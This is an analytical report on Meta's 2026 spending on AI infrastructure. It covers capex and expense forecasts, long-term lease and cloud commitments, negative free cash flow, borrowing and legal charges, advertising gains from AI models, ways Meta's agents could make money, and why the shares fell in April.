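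Such a jump is possible, since capex rose 57% between the first and second quarters. Bills for earlier deliveries may also contribute. Meta's property and equipment grew by $49.3 billion in the first half of the year, after $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortization, so it must have added around $62 billion of assets, but it paid only $49.1 billion in cash for purchases. Much of the $13 billion difference is presumably equipment Meta had received but not yet paid for, along with assets it acquired through finance leases.

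If fourth-quarter capex comes in below $49 billion, Meta will have missed its forecast, but not necessarily because it scaled back its plans. A late delivery or a bill due in January would also lower the fourth-quarter figure.

### How the forecasts changed

Meta revised its capex forecast twice more after April. Its expense forecast, which covers pay, depreciation, cloud services and other running costs, changed for different reasons.

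| Date of forecast | Capex in 2026 | Total expenses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115-135 billion | $162-169 billion |
| 29 April | $125-145 billion | $162-169 billion |
| 29 July | $130-145 billion | $165-169 billion |
| 21 October | $135-145 billion | $175-179 billion |

The top of the capex range has stayed at $145 billion since April. Later revisions raised only the bottom, which moved the midpoint up by $5 billion. In July, Meta said it was narrowing the range but gave no new reason. Analysts expected similar spending. Gerut reported that their average estimate had risen by more than $14 billion since April, to about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 total.

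Expenses did not rise with capex in April, mainly because depreciation lags behind spending. In the second quarter, for example, Meta spent $31 billion on capex, but its depreciation and amortization rose by only $0.4 billion from the first quarter, to $6.4 billion. Li also said the May layoffs would help offset the investment. The layoffs initially cost $1.18 billion in severance, but by the end of September Meta had about 66,000 employees, 12% fewer than three months earlier, according to 东方财富网.

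Legal charges account for nearly all of the later increase in the expense forecast. In July, Meta raised the bottom of the range to include $2.4 billion in legal charges. The October forecast includes another $9.9 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Without these charges, the October range would be about $163-167 billion, within the January range. Meta's forecast for expenses other than these charges therefore changed little over the year, while it raised the bottom of its capex forecast by $20 billion.

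The settlement affected Meta's promise that 2026 operating income would exceed the 2025 figure of $83.28 billion. In October, Meta repeated the promise only for results that exclude the $9.9 billion charge, as AlphaSense noted. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $12.99 billion for the third quarter, for a nine-month total of $54.6 billion. Its forecasts imply $21-28 billion for the fourth quarter, so the full year would come to $76-83 billion with the charge, below the 2025 figure, and $86-93 billion without it.

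### Why capex and expenses cannot be added together

Meta's April forecasts for capital expenditures and total expenses can't be added to get its total spending in 2026, because the sum, $287-314 billion, counts some equipment twice. If Meta bought servers for $110 million and recorded $20 million of depreciation on them in the same year, the sum would include $130 million for those servers. Expenses also include depreciation on equipment bought in earlier years, which used no cash in 2026.

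Adding Meta's first-quarter expenses of $33.4 billion to its capex of $19.8 billion gives about $53 billion, but this overstates its cash spending. The expenses included $6.0 billion of depreciation and amortization and $6.0 billion of share-based pay, neither of which used cash. Without them, Meta's running costs and investment came to about $41 billion, before taxes and differences in payment timing.

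Capex leaves out part of what Meta spends on computing. When Meta rents servers from a cloud company, the rent counts as an operating expense. In both April and October, Li listed cloud services among the reasons for rising infrastructure costs.

### What Meta has said about 2027

Li gave no spending figure for 2027 in April, and Meta still had none in October. According to AlphaSense, Meta said it was working on its 2027 budget and capacity plans and would be more specific on its fourth-quarter call. In *What To Expect Out of Meta By The End of 2026*, Sirois (2026) was still waiting for that call in November.

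Shortly before the July results, analysts expected capex to rise to $210-215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). The 2027 estimate is about 50% above the middle of Meta's October range for 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of that growth would be additional computing power without knowing what Meta expects to pay for memory.

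Expenses will also rise as servers from 2026 go into use and begin to depreciate. In late November, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Meta's 2027 operating expenses by $14 billion, to $227 billion, according to 新浪财经's *大摩重算Meta这本账* (2026). That would be 28% above the midpoint of Meta's 2026 range, or 38% above it if the 2026 legal charges are excluded.

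## What had Meta committed to beyond 2026, and how would it pay?

Meta had no capex figure for 2027 in April, but it had already signed contracts for that year and many years after. Susan Li told investors that Meta's contractual commitments, the future payments it has signed for and cannot cancel, rose by $107 billion in the first quarter. That is about one and a half times Meta's capex for all of 2025.

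According to Meta's transcript, the increase came from "multi-year cloud deals and our infrastructure purchase agreements." Some reports wrongly attributed all of it to cloud deals. Li did not say how much came from each, so investors could not tell how much of the $107 billion would become capex and how much would be cloud rent, an operating expense.

### What Meta had signed by April

Meta gave the details in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to the accounts in its quarterly filing. The amount due after 2027 is calculated from the other figures.

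| Obligation | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable commitments at 31 March | $237.67 billion | |
| – due in the rest of 2026 | $42.25 billion | |
| – due in 2027 | $47.65 billion | |
| – due after 2027 | $147.77 billion | |
| Leases not yet begun at 31 March | $182.88 billion | Start between 2026 and 2036, last up to 30 years |
| Contingent cloud purchases | Up to $14.72 billion | Over five years |
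| Further infrastructure contracts signed in April | About $24 billion | Several years |

The non-cancelable commitments are mostly for cloud capacity, servers, network equipment and data centers, with some for headsets and glasses. If Li's $107 billion refers to these commitments, they totaled about $131 billion at the end of December and grew by around 80% in three months. Commitments for leases that had not yet begun grew almost as fast, from $103.77 billion to $182.88 billion.

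These leases are missing from Meta's balance sheet because a company records a lease only when it can start using the property. Suppose Meta agrees to rent a data center for 20 years at $100 million a year, and the developer needs two years to build it. Meta has committed to pay $2 billion, but its balance sheet shows no debt for the building until the lease begins. Meta then records the present value of the payments, about $1.25 billion at an interest rate of 5%. At the end of March, its balance sheet showed $28 billion of operating lease liabilities, less than a sixth of what it had committed to pay on leases that had not yet begun.

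A signed lease also doesn't guarantee a working data center on the agreed date. BTW Media pointed out that grid connections and transformers can be late, and that a building designed years ago may not suit the newest servers. Meta does not disclose how well its contracts protect it against such delays.

### Can the figures be added together?

Some headlines combined Meta's commitments and leases into one total. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) reports almost USD 700bln in future spending commitments* appears to add three figures from the summer: $349.31 billion of commitments, $278.99 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and about $68 billion of leases signed in July.

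That sum would be too high if the commitments already included some of the leases. Both lines in the filing mention data centers, and Meta does not say that they are separate, but Li's explanation suggests they are. Li attributed the $107 billion increase in commitments to cloud deals and purchases and did not mention leases. Leases not yet begun rose by $79 billion in the first quarter, so they would have accounted for about three-quarters of that increase if the commitments had included them.

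Even without any overlap, the total is hard to interpret because it combines server orders due within months with rent due in the 2050s. The July leases run for 18 to 20 years, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s future AI data center lease obligations jump 53%* (2026), so their $68 billion comes to roughly $3.4-3.8 billion a year.

The $24 billion of contracts from April can be added to the March total but not to the June total, which already includes whatever Meta still owed on them. Adding Meta's server commitments to its capex forecast would also count the same money twice, because its payments for those servers become part of capex.

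### Why Meta rents as well as builds

Meta rents cloud capacity mainly because it is available sooner. On the follow-up call, Deepak Mathivanan of Cantor Fitzgerald asked what the cloud deals offered beyond short-term availability. Chad Heaton, Meta's vice president of finance, said the rented capacity would arrive gradually during 2026 and 2027 and would mainly run AI. Meta was still investing heavily in data centers it owned or leased, but much of that capacity would come online in later years, according to Meta's transcript.

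Cloud contracts have other advantages that Heaton didn't mention. They spread the cost over several years, while Meta has to pay for its own servers when it buys them. If a contract ends after five years, the cloud company is left with the aging chips. In return, Meta pays the cloud company's profit margin and gives up some of the control over chips and software that Zuckerberg presented as a strength.

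Meta was short of computing power at the time. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked whether underestimating its needs had held back revenue growth. Li did not say whether it had, but she expected the shortage to ease during the year. She said Meta gave priority to projects critical to engagement and revenue, but added that she wasn't sure any team "wouldn't like to get a little more compute right now."

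Renting also makes Meta's expenses harder to predict, because they depend on when the capacity arrives. Li named the timing of the cloud deals as a big source of uncertainty in the 2026 expense forecast.

### How much could Meta still cut?

On the main call, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein said that other companies had signaled a possible large increase in capex for 2027, and asked how this year's results might affect Meta's own spending. Li said that planning was "very dynamic" and that Meta was building flexibly, so that if it needed less capacity than expected, it could bring capacity online more slowly or spend less in later years.

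Her assurance holds for some of Meta's obligations and not for others:

| Obligation | Could Meta still reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Servers and data centers not yet ordered | Yes |
| Renewable energy contracts | Partly, because they set no fixed or minimum volume |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | Not the rent, though Meta can postpone buying servers for the buildings |
| Contingent cloud purchases | Only if the provider sells the capacity to other customers |
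| Non-cancelable commitments | Only by renegotiating or finding someone else to use the capacity |

Meta can save money by bringing capacity online more slowly if it hasn't bought the servers yet. For example, if a building rents for $100 million a year and will hold $1 billion of servers, Meta can leave it empty for a year and keep the $1 billion, but it still owes the rent. Meta has to pay for non-cancelable cloud capacity even if it leaves the servers idle.

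Li's claim about later years was better supported. At the end of March, Meta had committed to pay $47.65 billion in 2027, including some for cloud services, which are not capex. If its 2027 capex only matched the $135 billion midpoint of its 2026 forecast, at least $87 billion of that, or about 65%, was still uncommitted. In April, Meta could therefore still have cut its 2027 capex deeply.

But each new contract reduces that flexibility. By the end of June, Meta's non-cancelable commitments had reached $349.31 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Shopifreaks reported that $53.52 billion of this was due in the second half of 2026, more than Meta had owed in March for the last nine months of the year. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that the total was $454.52 billion by the end of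 September. It had nearly doubled since Li spoke of flexibility and was about three and a half times the implied December figure.

Meta would also find its obligations hardest to get out of if demand for AI collapsed, which is when it would most want to. Under the contingent cloud deal, Meta may owe little or nothing when demand is strong, because the provider can easily find other customers. If demand collapsed, Meta would need less capacity, but so would everyone else, and it might have to buy the full $14.72 billion. Subletting a data center has the same drawback. Meta's flexibility is therefore more useful if it alone has overestimated its needs than if the whole industry has.

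### Where the money came from

In the first quarter, Meta paid for its investments with cash from its own business and had $12.39 billion of free cash flow left over. It ended the quarter with $81.18 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, and $58.7 billion of debt.

Meta also saved money by not buying back any of its own shares in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it had spent $12.75 billion on buybacks, which return cash to shareholders. In the 2026 quarter, it still paid $1.35 billion in dividends and $4.42 billion in taxes connected with employees' share awards.

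Meta's cash and securities nevertheless fell slightly during the quarter, partly because of its commitments. One multi-year purchase agreement required it to set aside $5 billion, which it cannot use for anything else until it has met its obligations. Meta does not count this restricted cash in the $81.18 billion. Its restricted cash from all sources had grown to $13.8 billion by the end of June, according to its second-quarter accounts, so some of its contracts may tie up money well before payment is due.

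On the follow-up call, Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt said that if capex kept growing at this pace for a couple of years, Meta might have to borrow more and its free cash flow might turn negative. "What's the guardrail?" he asked. Li didn't name one, but said Meta had very compelling opportunities that it needed to pursue and was not "optimizing for a specific cash flow level this year."

Free cash flow turned negative two quarters later. The table's figures for the first two quarters come from Meta's results. For the third, free cash flow comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains and $2.12 Billion in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and operating cash flow is calculated from that figure.

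| 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $32.23 billion | $19.84 billion | $12.39 billion |
| Second quarter | $31.86 billion | $31.08 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Third quarter | $32.79 billion | $34.91 billion | −$2.12 billion |

Operating cash flow barely changed from quarter to quarter, so the extra capex came almost entirely out of free cash flow. Free cash flow will probably be much lower in the fourth quarter, because Meta's forecast implies capex of $49-59 billion. If operations bring in $36.21 billion, as they did in the fourth quarter of 2025, free cash flow will be between about −$13 billion and −$23 billion. Higher revenue this year should help, but operating cash flow would have to rise by more than a third to cover even $49 billion of capex.

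### The May job cuts

Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May, roughly 10% of the 77,986 it employed at the end of March. Li told investors that a leaner company could move faster and that the savings from the layoffs would help offset Meta's "substantial investments."

Nathanson was surprised that Meta had left its 2026 expense forecast unchanged despite the layoffs. Li replied that Meta expected to spend less on pay than planned, but that restructuring costs would offset those savings in 2026. The $1.18 billion of severance in the second quarter came to almost $150,000 for each person laid off.

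If each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $400,000 a year (an invented figure) and Meta stopped paying them at the end of July on average, it would save $1.33 billion in 2026, but severance would use up nearly all of that. In 2027 it would save the full $3.2 billion, which is only about 2% of its 2026 capex.

### Borrowing, legal bills and a new class of shares

Meta borrowed $24.91 billion in the second quarter, which raised its long-term debt to $83.66 billion at the end of June. Its cash and securities rose to $90.26 billion, but without the new debt they would have fallen by almost $16 billion to about $65 billion. About $6 billion of that drop was money that Meta moved into restricted cash. Meta had $22.4 billion more in cash and securities than in debt in March, but only $6.6 billion more three months later.

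Meta's debt is still modest for a company of its size. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, its operations generate enough cash to match the debt in about eight months. The size of future deficits matters more. If capex in 2027 reaches the $210-215 billion that analysts expected in July, and operating cash flow grows 20% from its 2026 pace, to about $155 billion, Meta would be short $55-60 billion that year, before dividends.

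Legal costs will draw on the same cash. Rijo reported that Meta's settlement with state attorneys general could cost up to $18.59 billion. Meta owes about $12.7 billion of this in annual installments over ten years, and the roughly $1.3 billion a year is manageable relative to its capital spending. It will pay another $5.3 billion only if certain conditions are met.

A separate case in New Mexico could be harder for Meta to pay. On 21 October, a judge there ordered the company to pay $25 billion over privacy violations, more than a quarter of the cash and securities it held in June. Meta plans to appeal, but warned in its filing that it might have to post a bond or other collateral during the appeal. Interest at 15% would add about $3.75 billion each year the judgment stands. Meta has set aside money for the case but has not disclosed how much.

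Gerut reported that Meta said the same day it would create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work and would shift some investment away from its money-losing virtual reality business. The new non-voting shares would let Meta raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

Zuckerberg's control rests on Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while publicly traded Class A shares carry one. In April Meta had 2.196 billion Class A and 342 million Class B shares, according to its *Form 10-Q For the Quarterly Period Ended March 31, 2026* (2026), so Class B had 61% of the votes but made up only 13% of the stock. Selling 250 million new Class A shares would reduce Class B's share of the votes to 58%, while selling non-voting shares would leave it unchanged.

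Unlike bonds, the new shares would not have to be repaid. But in this example they would shrink each existing shareholder's stake in Meta's profits by 9%, whether or not they carried votes. By contrast, Meta spent $22.92 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025.

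## What return could Meta show for the spending?

In the first question on the April call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what Zuckerberg would watch over the next 12 to 24 months to be sure that Meta was on its way to a healthy return on invested capital. Return on invested capital is a company's yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the money it has put into the business. If Meta spends $100 million on servers that add $15 million a year to its after-tax profit, the return is 15%.

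Zuckerberg called this "a very technical question" and gave no number. According to Meta's transcript, he first checks whether the models are good enough for a great product, then how fast the product grows, and only then how much revenue it brings in and how far Meta can cut its costs. He didn't think Meta had "a very precise plan for exactly how each product is going to scale" from month to month.

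He said Meta had worked this way for 20 years, and it built Facebook and Instagram into very profitable businesses. But because revenue comes last, investors can't easily tell a product that will make money later from one that never will. Waiting also costs more with agents than it did with social networks, because every task an agent does uses a lot of computing power.

Nowak asked about returns again in July, this time which of Meta's new businesses would be the first to show a material return in 2026 or 2027. Zuckerberg replied that he expected meaningful growth in all of them, according to Meta's transcript. In October, Zuckerberg still found it hard to predict how fast the Muse agent and the enterprise business would grow, but thought at least some of Meta's bets would probably beat expectations, according to 东方财富网's Chinese translation of that call.

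Meta has made progress on the first two of Zuckerberg's checks. Its best model came close to the leaders in October. In July he said 60% more people were using Meta AI each day than before the upgrade to Muse Spark. In October he said the average user's time with Meta AI had doubled since April. Revenue from these products is still very small, so Meta's evidence of a return comes almost entirely from advertising.

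### What AI added to advertising

Meta's ad revenue grew 33% in the first quarter because the number of ads rose 19% and the price per ad rose 12%. AI can raise both. If Instagram recommends better videos, people watch for longer and see more ads. Advertisers will pay more per ad if Meta picks ads that suit people better, because more people will buy something.

Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on ads and gets 100 orders, or $10 per order. If better matching raises orders by 6%, each one costs $9.43. The shop could then pay 6% more for its ads and be no worse off. Meta sells ads by auction, so competition between advertisers turns much of that improvement into higher prices.

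The table shows the main gains that Meta reported on its calls. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase.

| Quarter of 2026 | Change | Gain reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| First | Better ranking of Instagram Reels | 10% more time spent on Reels |
| First | Better ranking on Facebook in the US and Canada | 9% more time spent watching video |
| First | Improvements to the Lattice and GEM ad models | Over 6% higher conversion rate for ads that send people to a web page |
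| First | Wider use of the Adaptive Ranking Model | 1.6% higher conversion rate on the main parts of Facebook and Instagram |
| Second | Language models that work out users' preferences, in early pilots | 1% more conversions in advertisers' apps from Instagram |
| Second | Better models of users' interests, combined with GEM | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| Third | More relevant Reels on Instagram | Over 4% more time spent watching Reels |

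Small percentage gains are worth a lot to Meta. If a 1.6% gain in conversions raised all of its ad revenue by 1.6%, Meta would bring in an extra $0.9 billion a quarter. The true figure is lower, because the gain came from extending the model to ads that aim for purchases and other actions outside Meta's apps.

Meta measured all of these gains itself. Li said its ability to measure the effect of its ad projects was "pretty robust," which is plausible, since a company with billions of users can try a new model on a random group and compare the results. But investors don't know how long most of the tests ran or which changes failed. The gains also can't be added together, because they apply to different ads and apps, and extra time on Reels may partly replace time people would have spent elsewhere on Instagram.

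Li also gave other reasons for the growth, including more users, more ads per screen, a stronger economy than a year earlier and a weaker dollar. Some of these can be estimated from Meta's results. The number of ads shown rose 19% and daily users rose 4%, so ads per user rose about 14%. Chad Heaton said on the follow-up call that Meta had increased the share of ads in Instagram's feed and Reels, but that growth in users and their activity mattered more. Without the weaker dollar, the price per ad would have risen about 8% instead of 12%.

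AI probably accounts for a good part of what remains, but Meta did not say how much. Its growth also slowed later in the year. The number of ads rose 14% in the second quarter and 10% in the third, although the price per ad rose 12% and then 14%. The slowdown doesn't show that the new spending was failing, because data centers earn nothing until they open.

### How Meta gets more from its ad models

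Meta uses its large GEM model to train the smaller ones that choose ads. This technique, often called distillation, usually works like this:

1. Engineers train the large model on records of which people saw which ads and what they did next.
2. The large model estimates how likely each person is to respond to an ad. For example, it might give someone who has just bought a tent a 3% chance of buying a camping stove.
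3. Engineers train the small model to reproduce these estimates.
4. The small model chooses ads for users within milliseconds.

The estimates are more useful for training than the records alone. Out of 100 people with a 3% chance of buying the stove, 97 will not buy it, and in the records they look the same as people who would never consider it. The small model loses some accuracy, but Meta pays to train the large model once instead of paying to run it for every ad.

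The Adaptive Ranking Model uses costlier models only where they are likely to earn back the extra cost. Suppose a costlier model adds 0.1 cents to the computing cost of choosing an ad and makes the ad 5% more valuable. If the ad is worth 10 cents because the person seems ready to buy, Meta gains 0.5 cents, which more than covers the extra cost. If the ad is worth only 1 cent, Meta gains 0.05 cents, which is less than the extra cost.

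In advertising, Meta can compare the cost of additional computing power with the revenue it brings in, almost ad by ad, but it can't yet do this for a free AI agent that works overnight to plan a user's holiday.

### Do the advertising gains justify spending on agents?

The first-quarter gains are weak evidence about agents, because they came from specialized systems for ranking posts and ads. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, a week after the quarter ended. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was still working on using Spark to improve its recommendations and ads. Li said Meta also had much to do on its existing ad systems before it brought more of its language model work into ad ranking.

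An ad model predicts what someone will click on, and millions of advertisers already pay Meta for those predictions. An agent has to complete a long series of steps correctly, and Meta doesn't yet know who will pay for that. Its success with ads shows that it can run AI at enormous scale, but not that people will want its agents or that the agents will make money.

Zuckerberg answers this objection by saying that the same computing power and research serve both. The same servers can run agents or rank ads, and a model that can infer what people want should be useful for either. In October 2025, Meta already planned to merge the AI systems behind Facebook, Instagram and its ads into one, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

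The argument has become stronger since April. By July, Meta was using a language model to analyze the topic and tone of every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels, and had begun using Muse models to classify and summarize videos. It had also added a generative model to the system that finds suitable ads. In October, Zuckerberg said Meta was testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the recommendation and ad systems on its own. If it can, some of the money spent on Muse will pay off through advertising even if few people use the agent.

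Li added in July that Meta still had "numerous ROI positive places" in its core business where it would use more computing power if it were available. Servers bought for agents are therefore less likely to stand idle. But as long as computing power is scarce, a server that runs a free agent can't be used to improve ads, so the cost of the agent includes the advertising profit that Meta gives up.

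It is also unclear how much more computing power the ad business could use profitably. Companies normally choose the best projects first, so later ones tend to bring in less, but Zuckerberg said in April that Meta was getting "an increasing return" from its work on engagement and ads, and in October that it had not yet found a limit. The evidence is mixed. The gains of 8.3% and 15.7% on Facebook were large. But what Li called the biggest single improvement to Reels ranking so far raised the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%, though she said it had a stronger effect on time spent and sharing.

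The argument is weakest for Meta's most advanced models. Li said in July that Meta's reach should let it offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier." She believed frontier models would open up new markets, but then the case for them depends on products that have yet to earn much.

### How the agents could make money

Commissions and premium or high-compute versions of the personal agent were only ideas in April, and Li described revenue from consumer and business AI as something for the "longer term." Meta has since set some prices and added new ways to earn money:

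| Source of revenue | Plan in April | Status by the October results |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions on purchases | A possibility | Planned, with merchants paying; no revenue figure |
| Paid versions of the personal agent | A possibility | Subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month; number of subscribers not disclosed |
| Business agent | Free for most businesses; charges later | A mix of subscriptions and charges based on use, with a move toward payment for results |
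| Access to models through an API | Not a main focus | On sale since July; no revenue figure |
| Extra features in Meta's apps | Not discussed as agent revenue | Meta One subscription, launched by July |
| Computing capacity | Not mentioned | Offers from buyers, but no sale announced on the July call |

If Meta charged for results, it would sell the business agent the way it sells ads. A car rental company, for example, might pay for each booking instead of a monthly subscription, and would owe nothing for conversations that didn't lead to one. Zuckerberg wanted to turn this into an auction that would direct Meta's computing power to the businesses that could use it most profitably.

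He also said in July that Meta had received many offers for its computing capacity at "a significant premium" over what it had paid. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why Meta would sell capacity while it was renting more from other companies. Zuckerberg replied that there was nowhere near enough capacity to meet demand. He thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's capacity for a short-term profit, because he expected much higher margins from selling AI services that run on it. The offers suggest that Meta could recover its costs on some of its servers if its own products failed. But buyers would probably pay much less if the shortage ended, which is also when Meta would be most likely to have servers to spare.

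Meta does not report how much it earns from its agents. Its "other revenue," which excludes ads and hardware, gives a rough upper limit, assuming Meta records its agent, subscription and API income there. This revenue was $885 million in the first quarter, $1.01 billion in the second and $1.1 billion in the third. Li said most of the growth came from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to send messages on WhatsApp. Even if all $1.1 billion came from AI, it would be less than 2% of Meta's third-quarter revenue. 东方财富网 suggested in its summary that the AI business might begin to add revenue in 2027, but that large-scale sales would take longer.

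Zuckerberg thinks the Muse agent will eventually bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, as Karissa Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). According to the Chinese translation, the apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each US user, and he based the forecast on the shopping people were already doing through the agent.

Commissions alone are unlikely to bring in enough. If Meta charged merchants 3% (an invented rate) and a user placed one $200 order a month, Meta would earn $72 a year. If a quarter of the agent's 10 million users did the same, commissions would total $180 million a year. A user would have to spend $10,000 a year through the agent for Meta to earn $300 in commissions. Some people spend that much on travel and household shopping, but for Meta to earn $300 from most users, they would also have to pay for a subscription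 or see more valuable ads.

### How much the equipment would have to earn

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast by Meta. It assumes that Meta spends $135 billion on capex in 2026, the middle of its April range, and writes off the whole amount evenly over 5.5 years:

$135 billion ÷ 5.5 = $24.5 billion a year

$24.5 billion ÷ 3.56 billion daily users = about $7 per user a year

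Meta's stated useful life of 5.5 years applies only to certain servers and network equipment. Buildings last much longer and land doesn't depreciate, so the calculation overstates their yearly cost. But AI chips may become outdated in less than 5.5 years. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per year | Cost per daily user |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5.5 years | $24.5 billion | $6.90 |
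| Everything lasts 4 years | $33.8 billion | $9.50 |
| Everything lasts 3 years | $45.0 billion | $12.60 |
| 70% is equipment that lasts 5.5 years, and 30% is buildings that last 25 years | $18.8 billion | $5.30 |

These figures exclude electricity, repairs, staff and rented cloud capacity, and allow no profit for shareholders. To recover the $135 billion over 5.5 years and earn 10% a year on it before tax, Meta would need about $33 billion a year after running costs, or $9 per user.

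Meta's existing business could cover the $7 per user for a single year's investment. Its first-quarter revenue was almost $16 per daily user, or about $63 a year, so $7 is around 11% of revenue. But Meta will also invest in 2027 and beyond. If it spent $135 billion every year and everything lasted 5.5 years, depreciation would eventually reach $135 billion a year. That is $38 per user, or 60% of annualized first-quarter revenue. Revenue would have to grow a great deal to keep profits at their current level.

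At their current size, agents could cover only a tiny part of these costs. For 10 million users alone to cover one year's investment, each would have to bring in about $2,450 a year. With 1 billion users, the number Meta says it is building capacity for, the figure would be $24.50. That is well below the several hundred dollars Zuckerberg mentioned, but he was comparing with users in the US, where advertisers pay far more than in most of the world.

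### Revenue and profit after April

Meta's revenue kept growing quickly in the second and third quarters, but its operating profit fell. The table uses the results Meta (2026) published in July and those in its October release. The adjusted figures leave out the large legal charges in both quarters and the severance pay from the May layoffs.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Change from 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change from 2025 |
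|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60.80 billion | +28% | $64.60 billion | +26% |
| Costs and expenses | $42.03 billion | +55% | $51.61 billion | +68% |
| Operating income | $18.78 billion | −8% | $12.99 billion | −37% |
| Legal charges | $2.40 billion | | $9.89 billion | |
| Severance | $1.18 billion | | | |
| Adjusted operating income | $22.36 billion | +9% | $22.88 billion | +11% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 37% | Down from 43% | 35% | Down from 40% |

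The 37% fall in third-quarter operating profit was therefore due to the settlement with state attorneys general, not to AI. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the same adjusted profit of $22.88 billion. Gerut put adjusted earnings at $7.40 a share, compared with the reported $3.83, but wrongly compared the quarter's operating income with the second quarter of 2025 instead of the third. The adjusted figure may still reflect other legal costs, such as money set aside for the New Mexico case.

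Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, concluded that the ad business was still growing fast enough to pay for the investment. Profit supports that conclusion, since it rose in both the second and third quarters when one-off charges are excluded. But free cash flow had turned negative by the third quarter. Even without the legal charges and severance, costs grew faster than revenue, rising 42% in the second quarter and 36% in the third.

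Meta's first-quarter revenue was $14.0 billion higher than a year earlier and its operating income was $5.3 billion higher, so it kept 38 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as operating profit. On the adjusted figures, it kept only 14 cents in the second quarter and 18 cents in the third.

AI accounts for much of this change. In January, Meta expected infrastructure to make up most of the growth in its 2026 expenses. In the second quarter, Li also cited pay for AI specialists and "third-party AI token costs," the fees Meta pays to use other companies' models. Research and development expenses rose by $8.7 billion, or 67%, although these include some severance and work unrelated to AI. The virtual reality and glasses division contributed little, as its operating loss grew by only $0.1 billion.

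Depreciation and amortization rose by $2.0 billion in the second quarter, less than a fifth of the $11.4 billion increase in adjusted costs. Meta's profit margin had therefore narrowed before most of the servers it was buying in 2026 began to depreciate.

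## Why did the shares fall after a quarter of fast growth?

Meta's shares fell 8.55% on 30 April 2026, the day after the company reported its fastest revenue growth since 2021. Fortune (2026) reported a drop of more than 6% in after-hours trading on the evening of 29 April, and Kwok (2026), in *Meta’s fall shows punters crave clearer AI payoff*, put the loss at 10% early the next morning. The shares then recovered a little and closed at $611.91, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta, Microsoft, or Alphabet* (2026) gives as their price at the end of April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion*, reported the day's loss as nearly 9%, and Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026) called it the biggest fall in six months.

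A fall of 8.55% to $611.91 means that each share lost about $57. Meta had about 2.53 billion shares, so its market value fell by:

$57.21 × 2.534 billion = $145 billion

The loss happens to equal the top of Meta's new capex range for the whole year. Meta had just raised that range by $10 billion, but even if it wasted the entire increase, that would explain only about 7% of the loss.

Investors must also have changed their minds about later years. Suppose they concluded that Meta would waste an extra $10 billion every year from then on. At a discount rate of 7%, the yearly return they want for waiting, that would reduce Meta's value by $10 billion ÷ 0.07, or about $143 billion. Nobody knows whether they reasoned this way, but the example shows how a fairly small revision can move the price a lot if investors take it as a sign of what is coming.

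The wider stock market does not explain the fall. US stocks finished their best month since 2020 that day, according to Semafor's *Investors grapple with Big Tech’s AI spending spree* (2026).

### What analysts had expected

Meta did better than analysts expected on revenue, earnings and free cash flow, and worse on users and planned spending. The table's estimates for revenue and earnings come from Kwok, Newsday and Jain (2026), in *META Stock On Track For Worst Single Day Decline In 6 Months*. The free cash flow estimate comes from S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026), the user estimate from interactive investor's *ii view* (2026), and the expense estimate from *Meta stock slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results*.

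| | Analysts expected | Meta reported or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $55.5-55.6 billion | $56.31 billion |
| Earnings per share without the tax benefit | $6.67-6.82 | $7.31 |
| First-quarter free cash flow | $3.1 billion | $12.39 billion |
| Daily users in March | 3.62 billion | 3.56 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue | About $59.6 billion | $58-61 billion |
| Total expenses in 2026 | $163.8 billion | $162-169 billion |
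| Capex in 2026 | Less than Meta's new range | $125-145 billion |

Free cash flow was four times what analysts expected, but this was less encouraging than it looks. S&P Global attributed it to lower capex in the first quarter, which it said was mainly due to the timing of Meta's AI investments. Meta raised its full-year capex forecast the same day, so it had only postponed the spending.

The midpoint of Meta's second-quarter revenue forecast, $59.5 billion, was slightly below the $59.57 billion consensus that Jain cites. S&P Global called the forecast "ahead" of expectations, probably because it used a different set of estimates. Financial data companies survey different analysts on different dates, so a forecast this close to the consensus can be above one company's average and below another's.

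The forecast implied slower growth. Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was about $47.5 billion, so the midpoint of its forecast meant growth of 25%, down from 33% in the first quarter. Meta expected the weaker dollar to contribute about 2 percentage points of that growth, so without currency effects, growth would slow from 29% to about 23%.

But the midpoint was probably too low an estimate. Meta's first-quarter revenue had come in close to the top of its forecast range, and so did its second-quarter revenue, which grew 28% to $60.80 billion. Analysts who follow Meta would have known that it tends to forecast cautiously.

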